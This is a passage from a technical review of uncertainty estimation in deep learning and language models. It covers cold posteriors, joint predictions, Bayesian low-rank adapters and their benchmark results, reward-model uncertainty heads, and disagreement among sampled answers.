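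Izmailov and colleagues attributed the effect largely to data augmentation, which means training on randomly shifted or mirrored copies of each picture. These copies are not independent examples, so the loss is not a proper likelihood. When they reran Wenzel's code without augmentation, the effect on CIFAR-10 disappeared. In their own experiment on film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss.

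Augmentation cannot explain Wenzel's result on film reviews, because those experiments did not use it. The two teams used the same architecture but different samplers and priors. The prior variance was 1 in Wenzel's experiments and 1/40 in Izmailov's. Either the sampler or the prior could be responsible. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (2024) gives some support to the sampling explanation. With this architecture on film reviews, Gaussian approximations to the posterior benefited greatly from cooling, while sampling methods benefited very little.

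Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) showed in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* that augmentation, artificially strict selection of examples and a poor prior could each produce the cold posterior effect alone. They did not find the effect in a real curated dataset, which is evidence against Aitchison's account as a general explanation. They also cite Adlam and colleagues, who found cold posteriors in Gaussian process regression. The posterior there has an exact formula, so inaccurate sampling is not necessary for the effect. Noci and colleagues expect no simple fix.

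*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) defends cooling as a legitimate Bayesian method. It shows that when the model is wrong, cooling helps only if the ordinary posterior underfits the data, and that a cold posterior is the exact posterior for a different prior and likelihood. These results are a good reason to tune T. But the coverage theorem would still require the new prior and likelihood to be true, and choosing T because it predicts well does not ensure that they are.

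The effect also appears in reinforcement learning, where uncertainty should matter most because it leads a program to explore actions it has rarely tried. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested Bayesian versions of such a program on simplified Atari games at five temperatures, with 50 runs each. Colder posteriors, which understate uncertainty by design, still performed better.

### Exact sampling and distorted images

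A wrong model can still predict well. The best evidence for Bayesian averaging is Izmailov and colleagues' nearly exact sampling at T = 1, which beat an ensemble of 50 networks on familiar data and, by a smaller margin, at detecting unfamiliar images. The table gives the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 test images from other kinds of images, based on the confidence of the averaged prediction. The last row is a specialised detection method.

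| Method | CIFAR-100 images | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| Mahalanobis detector | 0.882 | 0.991 |

On distorted CIFAR-10 images, however, the nearly exact posterior did worst of the methods compared. When the distortion was severe, even a single conventional network did better. Cooling the posterior improved the results considerably.

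Izmailov and three colleagues later proposed an explanation in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). If a pixel is black in every training image, its weight never affects the training loss, so the weight's posterior is the same as its prior. Conventional training with weight decay shrinks the weight to zero, but each network sampled from the posterior has a random value for it. If noise then brightens the pixel, that value adds a random amount to the network's calculations. With a prior variance of 0.2, a hundred such pixels at full brightness would add noise with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2) ≈ 4.5 to the input of a hidden unit. The same happens with any combination of pixels that never varies in training.

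In a sense the posterior is right, since the data contain no information about that weight. The mistake is in the prior, under which the weight is probably far from zero. A bad prior can be corrected only where there are data, so a Bayesian network depends most on its prior for unfamiliar inputs, where users also most want a guarantee.

### Dropout and ensembles without a theorem

The popular approximations had weaker foundations than the exact posterior. Lakshminarayanan's and Wilson's teams objected that the variation in Monte Carlo dropout does not depend properly on the data. Ian Osband made a similar argument in a 2016 note, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. He calls aleatoric uncertainty "risk" and reserves "uncertainty" for the epistemic kind, which should shrink as more data are collected.

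The variance that dropout gives can differ greatly from that of the exact posterior. Suppose a one-weight network estimates a mean of 1 from n measurements with a noise variance of 1, and dropout keeps its output with probability 0.9. The dropout variance is 0.09 however large n is, whereas the true posterior variance, with a broad prior, is 1/n.

| Measurements | Posterior variance | Dropout variance |
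|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.09 |

The two match at ten measurements only by coincidence. With a fixed dropout rate, a program that explored wherever the predictions varied would never stop exploring this quantity.

Deep ensembles have no coverage theorem, and proving one would require assumptions about the networks' errors. Suppose, for example, that five networks estimate a number, that their errors are independent, and that each network is equally likely to be too high or too low. The range from the lowest estimate to the highest would miss the truth only if all five erred in the same direction, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%. The range would cover the truth almost 94% of the time. But real ensemble members learn from the same data with the same architecture, so their errors are not independent, and nothing limits how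 often all five err in the same direction. The good empirical results in the comparison by Ovadia and colleagues are a reason to expect ensembles to do well on similar problems, but they do not bound how often ensembles will be wrong.

### Two coins

The capability at stake is easiest to see with coins. One coin is known to be fair. The other has an unknown bias p, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. For a single flip, both coins have a 1/2 chance of heads. The probability of two heads is different:

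- for the fair coin, 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4
- for the unknown coin, the average of p² over all values of p, which is ∫₀¹ p² dp = 1/3

The first flip of the unknown coin gives information about its bias. After one head, the probability of another is 2/3, so the probability of two heads is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. With the fair coin, the probability of heads on the second flip stays at 1/2 whatever the first flip shows.

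A marginal prediction is about one outcome, and a joint prediction is about several outcomes together. The marginal predictions for the two coins are identical, so no score based on single flips, including log loss and every calibration measure, could distinguish someone who knows that a coin is fair from someone who knows nothing about it. The joint predictions differ because the probability of two heads is 1/4 for the coin known to be fair and 1/3 for the unknown coin. The difference, 1/12, is exactly the variance of the unknown bias.

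Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, use a more extreme coin, which always lands heads or always lands tails with equal probability. Suppose a player may choose between this coin and a fair one before each of ten flips and wants as many heads as possible. Someone who sees only the marginal predictions has no reason to prefer either, and always flipping the fair coin gives five heads on average. The better plan is to flip the unknown coin once, keep it if it lands heads and otherwise switch to the fair coin. This gives

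½ × 10 + ½ × (9 × ½) = 7.25

heads on average. Active learning works in the same way, because a label is worth paying for only if it would change later predictions.

Joint predictions also matter when a decision is made all at once. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) describes a website that recommends two films to a visitor, where the goal is for the visitor to like at least one. Half the visitors are type A and half are type B, and each visitor's type is unknown.

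| Film | Type A likes it | Type B likes it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 73% | 50% | 62% |
| 4 | 50% | 73% | 62% |

Films 3 and 4 have the highest marginal probabilities, but a visitor of either type has a 0.27 × 0.5 = 13.5% chance of disliking both. Films 1 and 2 together please nearly everyone.

Wen and colleagues prove a bound for any decision whose reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends on τ outcomes. Choosing on the basis of approximate joint predictions instead of the ideal ones lowers the expected reward by at most √(2d), where d is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal joint prediction for those outcomes and the approximate one. With d = 0.02 nats, the loss is at most 0.2. The ideal prediction is the exact Bayesian one, so the bound assumes that the prior and the model are right. They also show that a program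 that learns from a stream of data by updating a summary of that data needs information about joint predictions, even if its only task is to predict one label at a time.

### How well the older methods predicted jointly

Osband and colleagues tested whether popular methods had this capability. They generated random classification problems with two-dimensional inputs and two categories, using small random networks to set the true probabilities. They then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each method's predictions from the true probabilities, where lower is better, for one label at a time and for ten labels together.

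| Method | One label | Ten labels |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods were almost indistinguishable when predicting single labels, and deep ensembles, dropout and Bayes by Backprop did no better than a single network when predicting ten labels together. Ensembles improved greatly when Osband and colleagues gave each member a prior function, a fixed random network whose output is added to that of the trained one. Training corrects for this random contribution where there are data, but elsewhere the members still differ. The gain was largest when there were few training examples. Sampling did best but took orders of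 magnitude more computation.

The researchers also tested the methods on a game of repeated choices, similar to the coin game. Performance in the game correlated strongly with the quality of joint predictions but not significantly with that of marginal predictions. The test problems were tiny and artificial, and the networks had the right form for the data, so the differences between methods may not be the same size on larger problems. The results still suggest that less was lost in the move to language models than one might think, because plain ensembles and dropout were poor at the task for which epistemic uncertainty is most useful.

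### Successive predictions of a language model

A language model can make joint predictions without a second network because it predicts one token after another. The probability of two outcomes is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second once the first is in the text. A model that assigned heads a probability of 1/2, and then 2/3 after seeing one head, would have correctly represented a coin of unknown bias. A single model can therefore contain information about its own ignorance, even though the disagreement formula gives zero for a single set of weights.

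Pretraining rewards correct joint predictions. Log loss summed over a sequence is −log p(y₁) − log p(y₂|y₁) = −log p(y₁, y₂), the log loss of the joint prediction. When the training text contains repeated observations of the same unknown quantity, too little or too much uncertainty about that quantity raises the model's loss on later tokens.

Asking the same question in separate conversations does not recover this information. Each conversation starts afresh, so a model that gives an answer with probability p gives it twice with probability p², as if the answer were a coin toss. The model has to see its first answer before giving the second. But it may then repeat the first answer simply because text tends to be consistent, and not because it has learned something from it.

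Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, deal with this by training on pairs. For each input, the model receives two independent answers drawn from the real process and learns to predict both, with the first visible while it predicts the second. If it already has the right probabilities, the first answer is of no use. If it does not, looking at the first answer improves its prediction of the second, and the size of the improvement measures what it was missing. The measure for an answer y is

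V = p(y, y) − p(y)²

The true probability q of y can vary across inputs to which the model responds in the same way. If the model is calibrated on pairs, p(y) is the average of q over these inputs and p(y, y) is the average of q². V = p(y, y) − p(y)² is therefore the variance of q, which is also the mean squared error of p(y) as an estimate of q. If y has probability 1/2 on every input, p(y) = 1/2 and p(y, y) = 1/4, so V = 0. If y is certain on half the inputs and impossible on the other half, p(y) is still 1/2, so ordinary calibration can't distinguish the two cases, but p(y, y) = 1/2 and V = 1/4.

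Johnson and colleagues prove that this kind of calibration is equivalent to making the best use of the first answer, and they derive confidence intervals for the true probability from it. The guarantee needs no prior on weights, and it held up well in their tests on ambiguous images, artificial language and navigation. But it requires two independent answers to each training question, which ordinary text seldom provides, and it applies only to inputs like those on which the model is calibrated. When a question has one settled answer, the two answers are always the same, so p(y, y) = p(y) and V = p(y)(1 − p(y)). Predicting the pair then shows that the doubt is epistemic, but gives no information about its size beyond what p(y) already provides.

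Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested existing models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They gave models a series of observations in the prompt and checked a condition that any Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of observations doesn't matter. The forecast for a later observation must equal the average of the forecasts the learner would make after seeing the next one, weighted by their probabilities. For the unknown coin, the forecast for heads is 2/3 after a head and 1/3 after a tail, and

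½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/3 = 1/2

as it should be. A model that gave 0.8 after a head and 0.4 after a tail would average 0.6, so its forecast for the second flip would depend on whether it first imagined the other one. Probabilities like these do not come from any consistent belief about the coin.

Falck and colleagues found that the models violated this condition and that their uncertainty did not shrink with more observations as a Bayesian learner's would. They concluded that learning from examples in the prompt is not Bayesian. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, however, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that models started with biased expectations about coins but then updated them broadly as Bayes' rule requires, so most of the error came from those initial expectations. The two results can both be true, since roughly correct updating may still fail an exact test of coherence.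 But broadly correct updating may not be enough for a user who wants to separate ignorance from chance, because that requires the small differences between successive forecasts to be accurate. Both studies used models older than those available in late 2026.

### Do large models need Bayesian methods?

"Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI" argues that large models still need Bayesian methods. Its opening example is chatbots that confidently misread the chemical notation for sulphuric acid, which is easy to look up. Papamarkou and colleagues want models that can refer a case to a human expert when uncertainty is high, choose informative examples, and absorb new data without forgetting old tasks. They expect the largest benefits when people use a model outside the range of its training data, or fine-tune it on small datasets, where many different sets of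 weights fit equally well.

They acknowledge that Gaussian approximations depend on an arbitrary choice of how to parameterize the network, that work on Bayesian language models was still scarce in 2024, and that the field needed more convincing applications. They also concede that if measuring uncertainty takes much more computation than ordinary prediction, it may be wiser to use that computation for a better model.

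Some of the best replies came from Bayesian researchers, at the seminar that Fortuin and colleagues describe. Laurence Aitchison, a co-author of the Papamarkou paper, argued that pretraining doesn't need Bayesian methods. Aitchison said that when a model sees each training example only once, maximising the likelihood is equivalent to Bayesian model averaging, because the model makes every prediction before it has seen the answer and overfitting is not a concern. The argument does not hold when training data is repeated. Others said that priors on network weights do not express beliefs about anything, and that simpler methods, including some that give coverage without a model of the data, often take less computation.

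Daniel Roy, a statistician at the University of Toronto, offered a different justification for Bayesian updating, one that does not require the model to be right. Suppose N forecasters each assign probabilities to a sequence of outcomes. Start with equal weights and update them by Bayes' rule. The averaged forecast gives the whole sequence a probability of

(1/N) Σ pᵢ(y₁, …, y_n) ≥ (1/N) p_best(y₁, …, y_n)

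A Bayesian average that starts with equal weights on N forecasters has a total log loss at most log N higher than that of the best forecaster. With 1,000 forecasters, that is 6.9 nats over the entire sequence, however long it is and however the outcomes arise. No prior or model has to be true. But the guarantee is only relative to the best forecaster in the group. If all of them are overconfident about the same thing, the average may be too, and the guarantee doesn't establish how often a 95% prediction set contains the truth.

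Papamarkou and colleagues are right that large models need a way to separate ignorance from chance, and the coin example shows that a calibrated probability alone cannot do it. It does not follow that a posterior over weights is the best way. Deep networks do not meet the conditions of the theorem that would favour one, and the approximations that were practical to compute were often poor at joint prediction. Bayesian methods therefore have to be justified by how they perform. At the seminar, even critics of Bayesian pretraining saw more promise in fine-tuning, where there is little data and an adapter has few enough weights to make approximate posteriors practical to compute.

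## Bayesian methods applied to small adapters

Fine-tuning a language model on a few hundred labelled examples often makes it overconfident. To correct this, several research groups have frozen the pretrained model and placed a posterior only on the adapter. If W₀ stands for the frozen weights, Δ for the adapter's weights and D for the fine-tuning data, the prediction for an input x is

P(y|x, D) = ∫ P(y|x, W₀, Δ) P(Δ|D) dΔ

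To approximate the integral, the software draws N adapters from an approximate posterior and averages their predictions.

The integral treats W₀ as known, so it leaves out all uncertainty about the pretrained weights. Suppose a developer could pretrain a model twice and fine-tune both versions. Adapters sampled on the first version give an answer a mean probability of 0.9, and those on the second give it 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each case. The total variance is 0.05² + 0.35² = 0.125. A developer with only the first version would see a variance of 0.0025, which is 2% of the total. (Ensembles of copies fine-tuned from one base model miss disagreement for the same reason.)

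Estimating the posterior also requires a fine-tuning dataset. If that dataset is 500 labelled X-ray questions, the posterior can show how uncertain the adapter's weights remain after training, but it is little help in judging whether the base model can give the correct date of a treaty.

### Four ways to make an adapter random

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) included four of these methods in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark from the research institute SRI International. In each method the adapted weights are W₀ + BA, where A and B are the two matrices of an adapter with rank r.

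Laplace-LoRA, which Adam Yang and colleagues proposed in 2024, starts with an adapter trained in the ordinary way. It puts a Gaussian over the adapter's weights, centered on their trained values, with covariance (F + λI)⁻¹, where F approximates the curvature of the loss and λ comes from the prior. It assumes the logits change linearly with these weights. If J is the matrix of slopes, the logits for an input have a Gaussian distribution with covariance J(F + λI)⁻¹Jᵀ. The method samples logits directly from this distribution, so it needs only one ordinary pass through the network, plus the computation of J.

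If an ordinary adapter gives two options logits that differ by 2, its confidence in the higher one is 0.88. If the posterior gives that difference a variance of 4, averaging over the posterior lowers the confidence to 0.78. For two options, a variance of v has nearly the same effect as dividing the logits by √(1 + πv/8), which is 1.6 here. The posterior therefore adds little to temperature scaling unless the variance differs between questions.

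BLoB (Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation) applies Bayes by Backprop to the adapter during fine-tuning. It makes every entry of A an independent Gaussian and leaves B fixed:

W = W₀ + B(A_μ + A_σ · ε)

where ε is standard Gaussian noise, multiplied entry by entry. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and r = 8, BLoB has to learn 32,768 standard deviations.

ScalaBL uses only eight random numbers for the same layer. It inserts one for each of the adapter's r components between the two matrices, W = W₀ + B diag(s_μ + s_σ · ε)A, and fits their distribution in the same way as BLoB. Each draw strengthens or weakens the components but can't change their directions.

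Training-free Bayesianization (TFB) adds noise to a trained adapter. It first rewrites BA so that B's columns are perpendicular and have lengths s₁, …, s_r. It then adds noise of size σ/sᵢ to row i of A. B multiplies that row by sᵢ, so the noise in the layer's weights has size σ in all r directions. A binary search finds the largest σ that keeps the loss on a reference dataset almost unchanged. Because this σ depends on how sensitive the loss is to noise and on how much change in the loss is allowed, the result is a rather loose approximation to a posterior.

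| Method | Random part | When the distribution is fitted | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | All adapter weights | After training | 1 pass plus the slopes J |
| BLoB | A | During training | N passes |
| ScalaBL | r numbers per layer | During training | N passes |
| TFB | A, after rewriting | After training | N passes |

Sampled adapters add compute at prediction time, which an ordinary adapter does not. Each draw changes layers throughout the network, so the whole model has to run again for every draw, even though only a tiny fraction of its weights differ.

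Two newer methods change what is random or how the samples are drawn. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, switch each of the adapter's r components on or off at random, with probabilities learned during training, as in concrete dropout. Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning*, sample adapters with noisy gradient steps. They found that gradients in this kind of fine-tuning occasionally have very large errors, so they designed a sampler that limits their effect. It matched or beat leading methods in their tests. They also prove that it converges, but in a measure that can be small even when the sampler gives the wrong weight to widely separated peaks of the posterior.

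### What Bayesian Adaptation Gym found

Samplawski and colleagues thought earlier tests of these methods were too easy to reveal differences between them. Most used multiple-choice questions that the base model could already answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. Their benchmark keeps those tests and adds tasks with more to learn, such as working out the output of a logic circuit, where fine-tuning raised accuracy from 38.7% to 84.2%.

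The researchers used Qwen3 text models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and image-and-text versions with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They compared the four Bayesian adapters with ordinary adapters, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of ten adapters. Methods that average over samples used ten samples per prediction, and the results are means over four random seeds. Four of the five researchers had also developed ScalaBL.

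Temperature scaling was hard to beat on the usual tests. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. Accuracy was between 91.9% and 92.5% for every method.

| Method | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 0.056 | 0.350 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.033 | 0.221 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 0.057 | 0.285 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.071 | 0.245 |
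| BLoB | 0.033 | 0.217 |
| ScalaBL | 0.026 | 0.210 |
| TFB | 0.041 | 0.268 |

Temperature scaling achieved most of the improvement with one fitted parameter and one forward pass per prediction. The ensemble of ten adapters did worse, as expected if the adapters shared most of their errors.

To test the effect of the amount of training data, the researchers trained the same model on four sizes of Winogrande, a task in which the model chooses which of two names or nouns fills a blank. The table gives the log loss.

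| Method | 160 examples | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 3.030 | 2.614 | 1.415 | 0.362 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.636 | 0.583 | 0.516 | 0.369 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 2.540 | 1.803 | 0.738 | 0.358 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.652 | 0.605 | 0.466 | 0.338 |
| BLoB | 0.722 | 0.613 | 0.439 | 0.356 |
| ScalaBL | 0.803 | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.390 |
| TFB | 2.060 | 1.867 | 0.993 | 0.361 |

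With little data, most of the Bayesian adapters were far better than an ordinary adapter, and with 10,234 examples the methods were nearly equal. But with 160 examples, only temperature scaling and Laplace-LoRA had a log loss below 0.693, the result of giving both options 50% every time. BLoB had the best Brier score at this size, so a few very confident mistakes probably raised its log loss.

TFB helped much less. Training went through the 160 examples 125 times, which may have brought the training loss close to zero. The researchers used the training set as the reference dataset and allowed the loss on it to change by only about 0.3%, so the search may have permitted very little noise.

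Temperature scaling had an advantage that the table doesn't show, because the researchers fitted the temperature on 30,164 labelled examples that the other methods didn't use. Someone with only 160 labels has no such set, and someone with 30,000 would do better to train on most of them. Fitting a single number doesn't require that many examples, though, and temperature scaling also did well on OpenBookQA, where the set had 500.

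A model could also have a low calibration error without having learned the task. With 640 Winogrande examples and the 0.6-billion-parameter model, BLoB had an ECE of 0.016, the lowest of any method. Its accuracy was 50.1%, no better than chance, while an ordinary adapter reached 57.4%. BLoB's log loss of 0.694 suggests that it assigned each option a probability of about 50% on nearly every question.

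The researchers then added noise to medical images and asked yes-or-no questions about them. Every method became less accurate. Ordinary adapters stayed confident in their wrong answers, while BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA became much less certain. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

### Active learning

The strongest case for Bayesian adapters came from active learning. The task was to match a plotted curve to one of four formulas. Each method started with ten random labelled examples. In each round, the researchers trained a new adapter, scored 1,000 unlabelled examples and added the ten highest-scoring ones to the training set. Methods with several samples scored each example by how much the samples' predictions disagreed (BALD), and the others used the entropy of their single prediction.

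All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA had better log loss than the methods with a single adapter. ScalaBL did especially well, followed by the ensemble and TFB. BLoB, one of the best methods in the usual tests, was only about as good as dropout. Samplawski and colleagues suggest that ScalaBL avoids overfitting because it uses few random numbers, and that Laplace-LoRA estimates the curvature poorly from only a handful of examples.

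It is unclear how much of this gain came from choosing better examples, because these methods already had a better log loss with small training sets in the Winogrande test, where every method trained on the same examples. Training all of them on the examples that one method had selected would separate the two effects. The ranking also changed when the researchers trained on all 10,000 examples of the formula task. ScalaBL then had the worst log loss of any method, 0.141 compared with 0.092 for an ordinary adapter.

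Samplawski and colleagues advise anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier to collect a validation set and use temperature scaling. They see more use for Bayesian adapters when the base model knows little about the task, labels are scarce, or the uncertainty will guide a decision such as what to label next. The evidence supports this advice, although the active-learning result comes from a single task in the main experiment.

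### What the extra computation amounts to

In the benchmark, nearly all the methods had the same peak memory use during prediction, because the software ran the samples one after another. Laplace-LoRA needed much more memory, and the amount grew quickly with model size. The methods that used ten passes were all much slower than an ordinary adapter, and none was significantly faster than the others. Laplace-LoRA was also slower than an ordinary adapter, despite needing only one pass. A typical training run took only 5 to 20 minutes.

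*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes both adapter matrices, A and B, random, but controls each through a smaller random matrix, 9 × 9 in most of the paper's tests. A learned transformation gives the smaller matrix a more flexible distribution than a Gaussian, and fixed-size projections then expand that matrix into A or B. The method adds 0.42 million trainable parameters to an adapter with 4.48 million.

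They measured the resource use shown in the table themselves, on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and reran the rival methods from published code. Each column is scaled so that an ordinary adapter equals 1.

| Method | Training time | Peak memory | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | 1.117 | 1.004 | 4.36 |
| BLoB, 4 samples | 1.11 | 0.95 | 6.3 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, 2 samples | 1.229 | 1.003 | 1.516 |
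| Bayesian-LoRA, 4 samples | 1.229 | 1.003 | 2.790 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Bayesian-LoRA took 1.229 times as long to train as an ordinary adapter, against 3 times for a three-member ensemble. This difference is plausible, since one run with some extra arithmetic should take less time than three runs. The other figures depend more on the implementation. An ensemble needs three times the memory only if the developer trains all its members at once with separate copies of the frozen model. BLoB and Bayesian-LoRA both run the network four times for four samples, so the difference between their figures of 6.3 and 2.790 probably comes mostly from the code. The memory figures seem to describe training, which would explain why Laplace-LoRA appears to need little memory here but not in the benchmark.

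Bayesian-LoRA's uncertainty estimates were mixed in accuracy. On the 640-example Winogrande set, it reduced the ECE from 30.8% to 4.9%, but its log loss was 0.79, worse than temperature scaling (0.68) and BLoB (0.63). It did better under distribution shift. After training on OpenBookQA, it had the lowest ECE of the methods compared on questions about computer science, law and health, though its ECE on these was still between 11% and 17%. On engineering questions, its ECE was 20%, which was not the lowest.

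### Small heads on a reward model

Several groups have avoided repeated passes through a reward model's network by modeling uncertainty only in its output layer. The large model turns a prompt and answer into an embedding (a list of numbers), and a small output layer, or head, turns the embedding into a reward.

*RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares two versions of this idea with adapter ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. The first trains several small networks as heads and uses the standard deviation of their rewards as the uncertainty. Adding a constant to all of a head's rewards doesn't change which answer it ranks higher, but it can increase the standard deviation. If one head gives two answers rewards of 1 and 2 and another gives them 11 and 12, both assign the second answer a 73% chance of being preferred, but the standard deviation for each answer is 7.1. The training loss therefore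 pulls every head's rewards towards zero. It also keeps each head near its own random starting weights, so that the heads remain different.

The second version is a single linear head with a Gaussian posterior. For an embedding z, the uncertainty is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

where H adds up, over the training comparisons, the products of the differences between the two answers' embeddings, plus a term from the prior. The uncertainty is large if z points in a direction in which the training pairs rarely differed. To save computation, the researchers leave out the weights that would normally appear in H. As a result, u depends on which pairs people compared but not on which answers they preferred.

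The researchers trained on three datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, using base models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, though they tested adapter ensembles and dropout only up to 4 billion. Their main score rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalizes confidence in wrong ones. The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on one dataset.

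The choice of base model mattered more than the uncertainty method. On a general-purpose model, the heads did worse than adapter ensembles and dropout, which change how the model represents the text. The heads did much better on a model that developers had already trained to predict preferences. This makes sense because a head can use only what is in the embedding. If the embedding is the same for a correct answer and a subtly wrong one, every head gives the two answers equal rewards. The heads then agree on a 50% chance that either answer is preferred, even though a better model could tell the answers apart.

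*RewardUQ* doesn't test any of these reward models in reinforcement learning. A good score therefore doesn't establish that the uncertainty would prevent overoptimisation.

### Ensembles of specialists

Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan (2026), in *Soft Specialists*, propose training several adapters together during post-training. Example answers and human preferences often conflict, and a single adapter has to compromise between them. Their loss for an example with answer y is

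−(1/α) log[(1/M) Σᵢ pᵢ(y|x)^α]

where pᵢ is the probability from adapter i and M is the number of adapters. As α approaches zero, this becomes the average of the adapters' log losses, so each adapter has to do well on all the data. At α = 1 it is the log loss of their pooled prediction, so an adapter can be useful by doing well on only some of the examples.

They illustrate the difference with two examples. A generalist gives each right answer a probability of 0.3. One specialist gives 0.9 to the first right answer and 0.01 to the second, and another does the reverse. The generalist's probabilities multiply to 0.09 and each specialist's to 0.009, so ordinary Bayesian inference favours the generalist. Averaging the two specialists' probabilities gives each right answer 0.455, so the loss at α = 1 favours the specialists. The switch from generalist to specialists happens at α ≈ 0.56.

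During training, each adapter learns most from the examples it already predicts well. Adapter i receives a share of each example proportional to pᵢ^α, where pᵢ is the probability it assigns to the answer. The shares are sensitive to α for long answers because small differences per token add up. If one of two adapters has an advantage of 0.05 nats per token, its total advantage over 200 tokens is 10 nats. It then receives more than 99.99% of the example at α = 1 and 73% at α = 0.1.

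Disagreement among these adapters means something different from the width of a posterior. Cordero-Encinar and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, if one adapter can match the true probabilities, it minimises the loss on its own. The loss rewards disagreement where no single adapter fits the data. Such disagreement might reveal conflicting instructions in a training set, but more examples of the same kind would not remove it, so it isn't a direct measure of how much the model has left to learn from them.

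### From multiple choice to long answers

Most of this evidence comes from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer choosing among a few options. Size alone may not change the conclusions much. On OpenBookQA, an ordinary adapter's ECE fell from 0.209 with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.046 with 14 billion, which left little for a Bayesian method to correct. But with only 160 Winogrande examples, the ECE was still 0.241 at 14 billion parameters, and BLoB halved it to 0.119. A developer who fine-tunes a much larger model on scarce data for an unfamiliar task might therefore benefit from a Bayesian method.

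Lin, Guan and colleagues provide some evidence from larger models and longer outputs. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion, of which it uses about 3 billion per token, on competition maths problems that require written reasoning.

| Model and method | Log loss on reasoning | ECE on reasoning | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, ordinary fine-tuning | 2.165 | 12.2% | 49.8% |
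| 14 billion, temperature scaling | 1.96 | 10.7% | 49.9% |
| 14 billion, Bayesian-LoRA | 0.513 | 5.81% | 51.1% |
| 30 billion, ordinary fine-tuning | 1.096 | 8.96% | 61.8% |
| 30 billion, temperature scaling | 1.021 | 8.94% | 61.7% |
| 30 billion, Bayesian-LoRA | 0.721 | 6.32% | 61.9% |

Temperature scaling helped much less here than on multiple-choice questions, which counts in favour of Bayesian adapters. But better probabilities for a chain of reasoning don't necessarily show which final answers are wrong. On Wikipedia text, where the model predicts the next token, Bayesian-LoRA made a smaller difference, lowering log loss from 1.75 to 1.66.

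Long answers also make it harder to average over adapters. Suppose one sampled adapter would date an event to May 1921 and another to June 1923. If the software averages their probabilities with equal weight at each token, and each adapter gives the same year regardless of which month was written, the result is "May 1923" a quarter of the time, although neither adapter would give that date. The predictive integral averages over whole answers, so it gives "May 1923" a probability of zero. To match the integral, the software can use one adapter for an entire answer, or reweight the adapters after each token by how well they predicted the text so far. The first option produces several complete answers, which someone then has to compare by meaning.

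For a frontier model answering general questions, the frozen weights are the bigger limitation. Pretraining largely determines which questions the model can answer, but the integral over adapters treats the pretrained weights as certain. Sampling adapters also requires access to the weights, so users of a commercial API depend on the developer to do it. These methods are therefore most relevant to engineers who fine-tune open models on small, specialised datasets.

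When the output is long, engineers can sample several answers from one ordinary model instead of sampling several adapters. Writing ten answers with ten sampled adapters takes at least as much computation as sampling ten answers from the ordinary model. Multiple-choice tests can't show which approach is better for long outputs, because a single pass already gives the ordinary model's probability for every option. Neither Samplawski and colleagues nor Lin, Guan and colleagues compared their methods with repeated answers from one model.

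## Disagreement among repeated answers and signals inside the model

Sampling several answers from one model shows how much its own answers vary, not how much different models disagree. Suppose a user asks two models ten times each for the year a minor treaty took effect. If each model answers 1921 five times and 1923 five times, all the variation is within the models. If one model always answers 1921 and the other always answers 1923, all the variation is between them. The pooled answers have the same entropy in both cases, 0.693 nats.

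Someone with access only to the model that always answers 1921 would see ten identical wrong answers. A model might do this because its training text repeated a mistake. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) applies the entropy split to meanings, and it too counts all the variation in one model's answers as aleatoric.

That label is misleading for the question about the treaty's year, where the answers differ because the model hasn't learned the year. But if a user asks for any prime number, the answers may differ only because many are correct.

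### Self-consistency

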